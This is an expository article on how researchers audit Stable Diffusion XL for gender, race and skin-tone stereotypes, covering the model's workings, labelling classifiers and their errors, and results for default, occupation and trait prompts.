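# Stable Diffusion XL in bias research: stereotypes across occupations and social roles

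## What Stable Diffusion XL is and why researchers test it for bias

Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) is a computer model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI released version 1.0 in July 2023. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run or alter the model. Researchers use it to study social stereotypes in generated images. In a test called an audit, they give the model a short description, or prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", generate many pictures from it, and analyze who appears in them. Most audits use neutral prompts, which name a role or a trait but no gender, race or age.

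When a prompt asks for a photograph of a doctor without specifying sex, age or skin colour, the model still generates a person with particular traits, and researchers can count how often each trait appears. Because the people in the images do not exist, researchers count perceived gender and perceived race, which are the labels that a person or a program gives to a generated face.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

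SDXL is a diffusion model. During training, software takes a captioned image, adds random noise to it, and has a neural network estimate the clean image from the noisy version and the caption. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, Stability AI's technical report on the model, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_\sigma \, \| D(x_0 + n; \sigma, c) - x_0 \|^2\right]$$

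Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $n$ is the noise, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $c$ is the caption and $D$ is the network's estimate. The weight $\lambda_\sigma$ balances errors at strong noise against errors at weak noise. The network learns to estimate the clean image with the smallest average squared error.

To generate an image, the software works in the other direction, starting with pure noise. The network estimates what image might lie beneath the noise, given the user's prompt. The software uses that estimate to remove a little of the noise, then repeats the process until a clean picture remains. It uses no training images at this stage. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a copyright and trade mark case in the High Court of Justice, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith said that the model does not store its training data, although that data indirectly controls much of what it does.

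A prompt such as "a doctor" produces a different image when the starting noise changes, so each picture is one draw from a distribution of possible images. Podell and colleagues note that a well-trained diffusion model produces images distributed like its training data. If 70% of the training pictures captioned "a doctor" showed men, about 70% of the doctors generated by such a model would be men. Real models depart from this ideal, partly because their training is imperfect and partly because users deliberately raise a setting called the guidance scale.

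One striking picture is very weak evidence about a model. If half of all possible images for a prompt show women, the share in a sample of 100 images will usually be within about 10 percentage points of that figure, and the share in a sample of 10,000 within about one. These margins cover only random sampling error. Mistakes in labelling the faces add further error, which generating more images does not reduce.

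### The settings that audits report

The seed is a number that fixes the starting noise. With the same seed, prompt, software and settings, SDXL produces the same or nearly the same picture, so a published list of seeds lets other researchers repeat an audit. Sampling steps are the rounds of noise removal. Using fewer steps is faster but can leave visible defects.

The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At every step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and another without it, and the software combines them:

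$$D^w(x; \sigma, c) = (1 + w)\,D(x; \sigma, c) - w\,D(x; \sigma)$$

With $w = 0$, only the estimate with the prompt counts. As $w$ grows, the software exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. Many programs report $1 + w$ as the guidance scale, so a value of 1 means no guidance. Podell and colleagues used a scale of 8 and 50 steps for their sample pictures. They describe guidance as trading diversity for quality, which matters in a bias audit. If most training images of doctors show men, strong guidance may push the output towards the most typical doctor, so that other kinds of doctor appear less often.

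A negative prompt lists what the user does not want. The software usually uses it instead of the empty prompt in the second estimate, which steers the picture away from what it lists. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, a large audit of SDXL, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) used "cartoon, anime, 3d, painting, b&w, low quality" to keep their images photographic. This list names no social group, but it could still affect who appears because it changes the calculation at every step.

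Audits often leave the sampling settings at the software's defaults and treat the result as a property of the model. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) instead varies these settings while holding the trained model fixed. Its experiments include tests of the gender of a "lawyer" in Stable Diffusion 2.1-base, an earlier model than SDXL.

### What is inside SDXL

SDXL works mostly on a compressed version of the image, a 128 by 128 grid of numbers. A separate network, the autoencoder, expands this grid into a 1024 by 1024 pixel picture. The network that removes the noise has 2.6 billion parameters, against about 860 million in the first Stable Diffusion models. Two text encoders, with 817 million parameters in total, turn the prompt into numbers that guide this network. They are CLIP ViT-L, which Stable Diffusion 1 also used, and the larger OpenCLIP ViT-bigG. Their developers had trained them on images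 and captions before Stability AI adopted them.

A stereotype could therefore enter through the encoders as well as through SDXL's own training images. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues warn in *Stable Bias*, a 2023 audit of earlier generators, that it is hard to tell which component of such a system is responsible for its output. An audit that counts faces measures the whole system, so it cannot by itself identify which component caused a bias.

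SDXL also has an optional refiner, a second model that does the last steps of noise removal. Podell and colleagues report that it improves detailed backgrounds and human faces. When they asked users to pick the best of four images, 48% chose SDXL with the refiner and 37% chose SDXL alone, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 got under 8% each. Because bias audits examine faces, researchers should state whether they used the refiner.

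Stability AI announced a test version of SDXL in April 2023 and a research version, 0.9, in June. It launched version 1.0 on 26 July (SiliconANGLE, 2023) and a faster version, SDXL Turbo, in November. SDXL now has several successors. Black Forest Labs, a company founded by former Stability AI researchers, released the first models of its FLUX family in August 2024, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5 that October. Much of the audit literature on SDXL appeared after newer open-weight models had come out.

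### What Stability AI has disclosed about data and bias

Podell and colleagues write that they pretrained SDXL on "an internal dataset", which they do not name. They chart the heights and widths of its images and mention that a minimum size of 256 pixels would exclude 39% of the data, but they do not say where the images came from or who appears in them. Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-base Model Card*, the description that accompanies the download, has no entry for training data. The cards for the first two generations of Stable Diffusion listed LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion links to web images with their captions, which the German non-profit LAION assembled.

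The training dataset's name came out in the Getty litigation, where both sides accepted before the High Court of Justice that every version of Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B. It is still unclear which subset Stability AI used for SDXL and how the company filtered it. The judge observed that an image's presence in the original dataset does not show that a model was trained on it, because filters may have removed it first. This uncertainty matters for any claim that SDXL exaggerates its training data. AlDahoul and colleagues treated LAION-5B as the training set and examined 88,714 images from it. This is a sensible substitute, but SDXL's actual training data may differ.

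Both documents discuss social bias only briefly, and neither contains a measurement of it. Podell and colleagues acknowledge that large datasets "can inadvertently introduce social and racial biases" and that the model may make them worse. The model card has one sentence on the subject, which states that image generators can "reinforce or exacerbate social biases". The card also places "factual or true representations of people or events" outside the model's intended uses. Stability AI could cite that line if someone complained that SDXL's images of nurses do not match the nursing workforce. But it is a poor answer to the complaint that the images repeat a stereotype, because they can do so even if nobody treats them as factual.

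### Why auditors chose it

Researchers have strong practical reasons to test SDXL. The weights are free, and according to Stability AI's *Announcing SDXL 1.0*, the model runs on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 320,000 images for their study of occupations, 10,000 for each of 32 professions, which would be expensive on a service that charges per image.

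A downloaded copy of the model also stays the same. The owner of a hosted generator can replace the model, rewrite prompts or add filters without telling anyone, so an audit may be impossible to repeat a month later. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, chose an earlier version of Stable Diffusion because all its components were open to analysis. They contrasted it with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, whose safeguards against stereotyping the company had not fully disclosed. Podell and colleagues similarly justified releasing SDXL by arguing that closed models are hard to assess for bias, although they did not release their dataset. SDXL's model card lists probing the biases of generative models among the intended research uses.

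Researchers also test SDXL because of its reach. AlDahoul and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion as a tool that millions of people use every day, though that figure is for the whole family of models, and no comparable count exists for SDXL alone. Stability AI did offer SDXL 1.0 for download, in its own consumer applications and through Amazon's cloud services. Because the model is open, many people run versions that someone else has trained further, and an audit of the original weights does not cover those.

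### Audits of the earlier versions

The best-known figures on bias in "Stable Diffusion" predate SDXL or concern other versions, but the shared name makes it easy to attribute them to SDXL by mistake. Bianchi and colleagues tested version 1.4, with 100 images per prompt. Their method classified every image of a housekeeper, nurse or flight attendant as female, and 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. Luccioni and colleagues tested versions 1.4 and 2 along with DALL·E 2, on 146 professions. Among automatic captions that mentioned a gender, 38% mentioned a woman for version 1.4 and 33% for version 2, while women held 47% of the jobs in the labour statistics. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) tested version 1 and DALL·E 2. Reporters at Bloomberg generated 300 face images for each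 job or role, and found too few women in prestigious occupations and too many darker-skinned people among low-wage workers and criminals, according to the summary in *Stable Biases*. Bloomberg published in June 2023, a month before SDXL 1.0 came out.

These results may not hold for SDXL. Stability AI trained version 2 from scratch with a different text encoder, and SDXL changed the network and the encoders again. Naik and Nushi found that 66% of version 1's images of a "person" showed women, while AlDahoul and colleagues found that 65% of SDXL's showed men. The two teams labeled their images differently, so the change of version may not explain the whole reversal, but using the older figure for SDXL would still get the direction wrong.

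### The five steps of an audit

Audits of SDXL follow the same sequence of steps but differ in almost every detail. The choices researchers make at each step explain many of the audits' disagreements.

1. The researchers write the prompts. They pick a list of roles or traits and a template to put them in. AlDahoul and colleagues asked for "a photo of a person" to see the default, the mix of people that appears when the prompt names no role. For occupations they used a longer template that specified a close-up headshot facing the camera.

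2. They generate the images, many per prompt, with fixed settings and varying seeds.

3. They label each image. Most audits use a classifier, a program that assigns a gender, a race or a skin tone to a face, and some use human raters. Some pictures contain nobody to label: Bianchi and colleagues had to remove a fifth of their "taxi driver" images by hand because these showed only taxis. Luccioni and colleagues avoided fixed labels and grouped images by visual similarity instead.

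4. They choose a reference distribution, the mix of people to compare the images with. It may be equal shares for all groups, labour statistics, the training images or the output of another model. Training images are the hardest to use. *How I Met Your Bias* gives no baseline figure for lawyers in LAION-5B, because the captions in the training data differ too much from the prompts that people type.

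5. They compute a score. Suppose women make up 30% of a profession and 10% of its generated images. The images fall 40 percentage points short of equal shares and 20 points short of the workforce. Against the workforce this is amplification, an imbalance in the same direction as the real one and larger. If women also make up 10% of the training images for that profession, the gap from the training data is zero. AlDahoul and colleagues summarise many such shares with a standard deviation, which is zero when all groups appear equally often and grows as one group crowds out the rest.

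## How auditors label gender, race and skin tone

Audits record perceived gender and perceived race because a generated face does not belong to a real person whom researchers could ask. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) therefore write of "male-coded" and "female-coded" faces in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, an audit of eight image generators, and treat the coding as a property of the image. This is enough for a study of stereotypes, because someone who sees a generated picture of "a doctor" can also judge only by appearance.

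Most gender classifiers offer only "male" and "female", so a face of uncertain gender gets one of those two labels. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge non-binary identities but leave them out of *BiasIG*, a benchmark that covers SDXL and seven other models, because appearance does not reliably reveal them. Audits limited to these two labels cannot detect whether SDXL leaves non-binary people out or caricatures them. Giving human raters a third option changes little. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, a study of 1,200 pictures from three commercial generators, raters labelled only one image "other".

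Auditors also use different racial categories. AlDahoul and colleagues use six: White, Black, Asian, Indian, Latinx and Middle Eastern. Luo and colleagues use four: White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. They exclude Hispanic or Latino people because members of this ethnicity vary widely in appearance, so a visual label would depend on stereotypes. Wei and colleagues started with five categories, then merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others" when their classifier performed poorly on some of them. A face labeled Latinx in one audit must therefore go into a different group in the next, which can change the reported share of White people even if the images are identical.

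People also find race harder to label than gender. The raters in the hospital study disagreed about gender in one image out of 1,200 and about ethnicity in 176, or 14.7%. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, thirty observers sorted 100 pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion 2.1 by race and gender. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.611, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers gave each face its majority label, so a face that divided the observers counts the same as one they all agreed on.

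Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to label faces by race. The raters identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time, but they often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Some of the error in automatic race labels therefore comes from the categories themselves, so a better program would not remove it.

### The classifier behind the largest audit

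AlDahoul and colleagues built their own classifier for SDXL's images. It works in three stages.

1. A face detector called MTCNN finds the face in the picture. The researchers discard any detection with a confidence score of 0.9 or less.

2. A neural network, ResNet-50, converts the face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar faces. The network had already learned from millions of photographs, many of them of celebrities. The researchers removed its top layers and kept the embedding that the remaining layers produce.

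3. A support vector machine assigns the label. This is a program that learns a boundary between groups of points, placing it as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. The researchers trained one for race and another for gender, with a setting that allows curved boundaries.

The examples for the third stage came from FairFace, a public collection of face photographs labeled for race, gender and age. AlDahoul and colleagues trained on 86,744 of these photographs and tested on another 10,954.

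Face detection affects the results because a picture without a detectable face is left out of the count. Wei and colleagues replaced such pictures with new ones. They lost the most images when they asked for a "fearful" person, since several models drew people covering their faces with both hands. Their detector also rejected cartoons. The resulting percentages therefore cover only images with detectable faces, which may differ from the full set a user would get.

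AlDahoul and colleagues' classifier labeled race correctly in 73% of the FairFace test photographs using the dataset's seven categories, and in 78% when the researchers merged East Asian and Southeast Asian into one group. With all seven categories, FairFace's own classifier was right 72% of the time and CLIP 64%. AlDahoul and colleagues' classifier labeled gender correctly in 94% of the photographs. Asian faces were the easiest to label by race, followed by Black faces, and Latinx and Middle Eastern faces were the hardest.

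On SDXL images, accuracy was even higher, at 88% for race and 100% for gender. Every race became easier to label except Latinx, which became harder. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that SDXL's training data may include pictures labelled Latinx that closely resemble Indian and Middle Eastern people.

### What the 88% measures

In that test, AlDahoul and colleagues used SDXL to generate 10,000 close-up portraits for each race by naming the race in the prompt. No person labelled the images, and the classifier's label counted as correct if it matched the race in the prompt. The score therefore depends on both whether SDXL draws a face that fits the prompt and whether the classifier places that face in the matching group.

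If SDXL draws a narrow, stereotyped version of each group, its faces will be easy to tell apart, and the classifier will score higher without being any better. Sharp portraits facing the camera are also easier to label than everyday photographs. AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that their classifier is particularly suited to SDXL's images. Their test supports this for prompts that name a race, but most of their audit uses neutral prompts, which may produce more ambiguous faces.

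Wei and colleagues also checked their labels against the words in their prompts. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) does the same for three classifiers, using 1,832 faces from FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. FairFace's classifier and CLIP agreed with the prompt on race for 95–96% of the faces, and DeepFace for 88%. The study treats the group named in the prompt as certain to be the true one, but the image model may not have followed the prompt.

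In a better test, Luo and colleagues compared six automatic tools with labels from ten trained annotators. The annotators, who came from several racial and national backgrounds, labelled the main person in each of 1,000 generated images and cross-checked the results.

| Tool | Sex (% correct) | Race (% correct) | Age (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 71.4 | 37.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4 | 77.1 | 69.6 |
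| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2 | 88.5 | 32.4 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 61.5 |
| InternVL | 100.0 | 74.3 | 82.1 |
| InternVL, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 98.6 | 95.2 |

CLIP's score for race is more than 20 percentage points lower here than in the test on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The two studies used different images, so the gap may have several causes, but a gap in this direction would be expected if checking against the prompt inflates a classifier's score. Using CLIP to label SDXL's images creates another problem, because both of SDXL's text encoders are CLIP-type models. If CLIP links a word to a certain kind of face, SDXL may draw that face and CLIP may then match it to the same word, even where people would not.

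Luo and colleagues used only three age groups, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. CLIP and MiniCPM-V-2 did little or no better.

Luo and colleagues' best tool is InternVL, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, which they trained further on FairFace images. It scored 98.6% for race, but that is not directly comparable with the 88% scored by AlDahoul and colleagues' classifier. Luo and colleagues have no Latinx or Middle Eastern category, and those are the groups the other classifier labelled least accurately.

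An average accuracy score can also hide errors concentrated in some groups. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) studied 12,000 synthetic faces and found that gender classifiers made more mistakes on "less-attractive" faces, especially those of non-White women. This could distort a comparison between prompts such as "a poor person" and "a beautiful person", because the error rate may differ between the two sets of faces. *Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models*, an audit of ten Stable Diffusion models, assumes that DeepFace is accurate enough and lists this assumption as a limitation.

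### How labelling errors change a percentage

Errors in opposite directions do not usually cancel out. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give a simple model of the problem. Let $p$ be the true share of women in a set of images, $\alpha_w$ the probability that the classifier labels a woman correctly, and $\alpha_m$ the same probability for a man. The expected measured share is

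$$\hat{p} = p\,\alpha_w + (1-p)(1-\alpha_m)$$

Suppose that 5% of the images show women and the classifier is right 94% of the time for both women and men. The measured share of women is then 0.05 × 0.94 + 0.95 × 0.06, or 10.4%, about twice the true share. The first term counts women labelled correctly, and the second counts men labelled as women. The second term is larger, so more than half of the faces labelled as women are men.

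If the two accuracy rates are known, the formula can run backwards:

$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - (1-\alpha_m)}{\alpha_w + \alpha_m - 1}$$

Teo and colleagues tested a correction for classifier errors on images from an earlier Stable Diffusion model, which people had also labelled by hand. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", the hand labels showed that 18.6% of the images were of women. CLIP, with an average accuracy of 98.7%, classified 20.3% as women, and the correction brought that estimate to 18.7%. It worked even though the researchers had measured CLIP's error rates on photographs of real celebrities rather than on generated images.

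Gender labels for SDXL images are quite reliable. The classifier of AlDahoul and colleagues labelled none of 10,000 firefighter images as female. If it mislabelled even 1% of men, it would have counted about 100 women. It labelled 99.3% of nurses as female, so at most 0.7% of the nurses can be women it mislabelled as men. These prompts named no gender, so the results are better evidence than the classifier's perfect score on prompts that specified "male" or "female". The labels may be less reliable for prompts that produce more androgynous faces.

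Errors in race labels are harder to correct. With six groups, an auditor needs to know how often the classifier mislabels each group as each of the other five, and those rates may change with the prompt.

### A check on images with known proportions

The supplement to AlDahoul and colleagues' study lets readers check the race labels on pictures of people at work. It gives results for SDXL-Inc, their altered version of SDXL, which picks one of six races at random for each image, so each race should make up 16.7% of the pictures. With 10,000 pictures per occupation, chance alone would rarely move a share by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

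The classifier labelled 5.7% of SDXL-Inc's doctors as Latinx and 27.7% as Middle Eastern. The Latinx share is 11 points below the target and the Middle Eastern share is 11 points above it, while the other four groups are all within 2 points. The simplest explanation is that the classifier labelled about two thirds of the doctors meant to be Latinx as Middle Eastern.

This could be a labelling error, in which the classifier mislabels doctors who would look Latinx to most people. That would fit its weak performance on Latinx faces in both earlier tests. It could also be a generation error, in which SDXL-Inc is meant to draw a Latinx doctor but produces a face that most people would call Middle Eastern. AlDahoul and colleagues raise this second possibility when they compare SDXL-Inc with a rival method, noting that such models sometimes produce a different race from the intended one.

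If the classifier simply missed a fixed fraction of Latinx faces, the shortfall would be about the same in every occupation. It varies a great deal:

| Occupation (SDXL-Inc) | Latinx (%) | Middle Eastern (%) | White (%) | Indian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended share | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Doctor | 5.7 | 27.7 | 16.9 | 17.3 |
| Chef | 6.6 | 20.2 | 22.1 | 17.3 |
| Computer engineer | 7.4 | 21.2 | 17.2 | 21.7 |
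| Soldier | 16.8 | 16.2 | 16.6 | 16.3 |
| Sushi chef | 21.6 | 11.3 | 18.3 | 15.9 |

Soldiers come out almost exactly as intended, and sushi chefs show the opposite error. Some of the missing Latinx faces seem to have been counted as White among chefs and as Indian among computer engineers. The job title must therefore change the faces in a way that affects the label. Labelling error is still possible, because a classifier can fail on one kind of Latinx face and succeed on another, but no single correction would work for every occupation.

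AlDahoul and colleagues also tested a method that leaves SDXL unchanged and has GPT-4 add a randomly chosen race to the prompt. The images of doctors again had too few Latinx labels (9.1%) and too many Middle Eastern ones (23.5%), and the images of soldiers again did not. The extra training in SDXL-Inc therefore cannot be the only cause, although it may have made the problem worse. Both methods use the original SDXL and the same classifier, and the published percentages are not enough to tell which one causes the problem.

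Human raters could label the doctors too, but that might not settle the matter, since the raters in the study by Wei and colleagues confused the same groups. It is more practical to combine the Latinx and Middle Eastern categories, which together make up 33.3% of SDXL-Inc's doctors, exactly the intended third. In the original SDXL, 22.6% of doctors were labeled Middle Eastern and 3.1% Latinx, and the combined figure of 25.7% is more reliable than either one alone.

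### Measuring skin tone

Some auditors measure skin tone instead of race. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, argue that skin tones vary widely within every racial group and that no tone belongs to one group alone. They want to avoid treating race as a biological category that a computer can read from a face. Luo and colleagues label race instead, arguing that people recognise it by many features besides skin colour.

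Labelling race and labelling skin tone are both reasonable choices, because they measure different things. If one prompt produces only White people and another only East Asian people with equally light skin, only an audit of race will detect the difference. If two prompts both produce only Black people, but with much darker skin for the second, only an audit of skin tone will detect it. Skin tone is the right measure for colourism, which is discrimination against people with darker skin, including within a racial group.

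Auditors first separate skin from everything else in the picture. Wilson and colleagues use a neural network that marks the regions showing skin, and they drop images where skin covers less than 10% of the picture. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) locates 468 points on the face and uses them to remove features such as the eyes, lips and nose.

Both teams then convert the remaining pixels to CIELAB, a colour system that matches human vision more closely than the red, green and blue values in an image file. $L^*$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, $a^*$ runs from green to red, and $b^*$ runs from blue to yellow. Wilson and colleagues combine the last two into a hue angle, $h^* = \arctan(b^*/a^*)$, which is larger for yellower skin and smaller for redder skin. They include hue because research on real people has found more discrimination against those with yellower skin,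 and a scale from light to dark does not measure that difference.

Wilson and colleagues group similar skin pixels and take a weighted average of the three largest groups to get one value per image. They count a tone as light if $L^*$ is above 60 and as yellowish if $h^*$ is above 55 degrees. These cut-offs make results easier to summarize, but they put faces with a lightness of 59 and 61 in different classes even though the two look almost the same.

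Ding and colleagues report their results on the Monk scale, which has ten skin tones from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). They take the median colour of the skin pixels and find the nearest of the ten reference colours. The distance between two colours in CIELAB is, in its simplest form,

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

The Monk scale is easy to explain to the public, but it discards detail. Its steps are ranks, so the difference between 3 and 4 may not equal the difference between 7 and 8.

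Ding and colleagues also measure only one face per prompt, a composite portrait made by aligning many pictures and taking the median of each pixel. They estimate the portrait's skin tone and predict its gender with a program called OpenFace. The composite shows what is typical, but its labels don't show how often each gender or skin tone appears. If 60% of a prompt's pictures show men and 40% show women, the portrait still gets a single gender label.

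Wilson and colleagues instead use colour distance to measure how much skin tone varies among the images for one prompt. They calculate it with CIEDE2000, a more complicated formula that matches human perception better, and average the $\Delta E$ between each image and the mean colour for the prompt. Citing earlier research on facial skin, they treat a value below 5 as a sign that viewers may not notice any difference. This somewhat understates the variation, because the value is a distance from the mean. Two faces that each lie 4 units from the mean, in opposite directions, are about 8 units apart, and a viewer could probably tell them apart.

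All these methods measure the colour of pixels, which depends on the lighting in the picture as well as on the skin. Wilson and colleagues tried to keep the lighting consistent by adding "neutral background, daylight" to every prompt, although SDXL may not follow the instruction equally well for every subject. Ding and colleagues used minimal prompts that didn't specify the lighting. If SDXL tends to place "a prisoner" in a dim cell and "a doctor" in a bright clinic, part of the measured difference in skin tone will come from the lighting.

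## Who appears for "a person", and how social roles and traits change that

If 90% of a model's pictures of some role show men, there are two possible reasons. The model may draw mostly men whatever the prompt, or naming the role may have pushed the share up. An association is a shift away from the default, the mix for "a person", when the prompt names a role or a trait. For men it is a simple subtraction:

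$$\text{association} = p(\text{men} \mid \text{role}) - p(\text{men} \mid \text{a person})$$

A model can have a lopsided default without any association, or strong associations around a balanced default. Two imaginary models show the difference:

| Prompt | Model A: men (%) | Model B: men (%) |
|---|---|---|
| a person | 80 | 50 |
| an engineer | 80 | 90 |
| a nurse | 80 | 10 |

Model A under-represents women to the same degree for every prompt, so its pictures do not link either gender to a job. Model B produces a balanced mix for "a person" but shifts 40 points towards men for engineers and 40 points towards women for nurses. Its three rows average 50%, so an audit that pooled all the pictures would find no imbalance.

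Adding a trait to the prompt can also reverse which gender appears more often. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) studied several AI platforms and found that women appeared more often than men for "person" but less often for "competent person". The direction of the bias an audit finds can therefore depend on which prompt it uses.

Luo and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They call a fixed default "ignorance" and attribute it to groups being rare in the training data. They call an association "discrimination" and attribute it to words and groups often occurring together in that data. Their score uses pairs of opposite prompts, such as "rich" and "poor". It rises towards discrimination if a group's share is above its real-world share for one prompt and below it for the other, and falls towards ignorance if the share is too high for both or too low for both. SDXL scored 62.5 on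 a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is an even balance.

That result suggests that SDXL has associations as well as a skewed default, but the score can miss some of them. Suppose a group makes up 50% of real people, and a model draws it in 90% of "rich" pictures and 70% of "poor" ones. The shares differ by 20 points, but both are above 50%, so the score counts the pair purely as ignorance. Subtracting the default avoids this problem if the auditor has measured the default well.

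### The default for "a photo of a person"

In the largest measurement of who SDXL depicts by default, AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 images with the prompt "a photo of a person" and labelled them with their classifier.

| Perceived race or gender | Share of images (%) |
|---|---|
| White | 47 |
| Black | 33 |
| Indian | 5 |
| Asian | 3 |
| Latinx and Middle Eastern together | about 12 |
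| Men | 65 |
| Women | 35 |

If all six races appeared equally often, each would make up 16.7% of the images. White people appear nearly three times as often as that, and Black people twice as often. Asian people make up 3%, which is very low compared with both an equal share and the world population, since the category covers East and Southeast Asia, where more than a quarter of the world's people live. White faces were even more common in the sample of LAION-5B images used for comparison than in SDXL's output.

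In their discussion of these results, AlDahoul and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of SDXL's faces are White males. Their own figures rule this out. Only 47% of the faces are White, so White men cannot make up more than 47%, and they reach that figure only if no White woman appears at all. The lowest possible share is 12%. If every one of the 53% of faces that are not White were male, another 12% of the images would still have to show White men to bring the total for men to 65%:

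$$47 + 65 - 100 = 12 \;\le\; \text{White men (\%)} \;\le\; 47$$

If each race had the same gender mix, White men would make up about 31% of the images. They may well be the most common combination of race and gender, but that is a much weaker claim.

AlDahoul and colleagues support their statement by citing Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, which tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 138 prompts for front-facing photographs. Ghosh and Caliskan used CLIP to measure how closely the model's pictures of "a person" resembled its pictures of people with a stated gender or nationality, and they also examined the images by eye. The "person" pictures were closest to those of light-skinned Western men. This shows which group the typical picture resembles most, but not what share of the pictures show that group, and it concerns a model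 earlier than Stable Diffusion XL.

The 47% figure may not hold for other prompts that name no role. AlDahoul and colleagues also tried five more elaborate descriptions, including "a headshot of a person with the Eiffel Tower in the background" and "a headshot of a person with green hair and eyeglasses". The great majority of SDXL's pictures for all five showed White people. The Eiffel Tower might reasonably suggest someone in France, but green hair and glasses suggest no particular race.

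Even near-synonyms can produce different results. Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested two commercial generators and found opposite gender defaults. One of them, GPT Image 1.5, drew men in more than 90% of its pictures of "a human being" and "an individual", but women in 72.5% of its pictures of "someone". SDXL may react differently to these words, but the finding is a good reason to measure a default with several neutral phrases, because an unusual result for one phrase would distort every association that an auditor calculates from it.

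### An early test by The Washington Post

In November 2023 The Washington Post published SDXL pictures that introduced many readers to bias in AI-generated images. FlowingData's *demonstration of bias in ai generated images* (2023) credits the work to Nitasha Tiku, Kevin Schaul and Szu Yu Chen. Their prompts included "a portrait photo of a person at social services" and "a portrait photo of a productive person". The photography news site PetaPixel then ran the same prompts through Midjourney and an older version of DALL·E and compared the results.

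According to PetaPixel's *Which AI Image Generator is The Most Biased?* (2023), SDXL's pictures of social services showed only non-White people. Midjourney's showed only White people, although PetaPixel was not sure Midjourney had understood the request, and DALL·E's fell in between. SDXL also did badly on diversity for "a productive person". Its pictures of "Muslim people" showed only men with head coverings, while nearly all of Midjourney's showed women with head coverings. PetaPixel called SDXL's pictures of a person cleaning "downright offensive" and judged DALL·E the least stereotyped of the three.

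The people in the social services pictures do not match the users of at least one large American programme. White people are the largest group of recipients of SNAP, the federal food assistance formerly known as food stamps, at more than 35%, according to the American anti-hunger organisation FRAC (2026). African Americans make up nearly 25%, and the race of another 17% is unknown. The comparison is loose because the prompt names no country and "social services" covers much more than food aid.

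These tests displayed examples rather than counts. A small display can easily be one-sided by chance. If a third of the pictures a prompt could produce showed White people, about one in five sets of four pictures would include none. But the newspaper's prompts were well chosen, and later audits with thousands of images per prompt found the same kind of contrast.

### Eight traits, from "winner" to "criminal"

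AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 SDXL images for each of eight words that describe a person without naming an occupation: winner, beautiful, intelligent, parent, sibling, poor, criminal and terrorist. White people were heavily over-represented for the first five. Most of the images for "poor" and "criminal" showed Black people. For "terrorist", a classifier labelled faces as Middle Eastern most often and none as White.

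Black people make up 33% of the images for the default prompt, "a person", and more than half of those for "a criminal", a rise of at least 17 points. White people fall from 47% for "a person" to zero for "a terrorist". Middle Eastern people make up at most about 12% of the default images, since that figure also includes Latinx people. Their share rises to at least 20% for "a terrorist", because they are the largest of the five groups left when white people are absent. The exact size of this rise is less certain because Middle Eastern is one of the labels the classifier gets wrong most often.

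Traits also change the gender balance. SDXL's default is 65% men, but the vast majority of the people it generates for "beautiful" are women. For "intelligent", the vast majority are men, which strengthens the default imbalance. An audit that recorded only which gender was in the majority would miss this increase. AlDahoul and colleagues summarise the gender imbalance across the eight traits and eight occupations with a standard deviation of 40.3 percentage points, which corresponds to a typical split of about 90 to 10.

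Of the eight words, "parent" and "sibling" are the hardest to explain, because White people dominate both even though neither has an obvious connection with success or high status. A link between White faces and praise, and between darker faces and blame, therefore does not explain all the results. These two results, along with the pictures of people with green hair or the Eiffel Tower, suggest that SDXL draws mostly White people for many ordinary prompts, and that the bare phrase "a photo of a person" produces unusually many Black faces. If so, subtracting that phrase's shares exaggerates the link between "winner" and White people and understates the link between "criminal" and Black people. Auditors could check this by using a range of everyday prompts as the baseline.

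Some of these associations are older than SDXL. Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 linked attractiveness with White people, "thug" with Black people and "terrorist" with brown-skinned, bearded men. Changes to the network and text encoders between that version and SDXL did not remove them.

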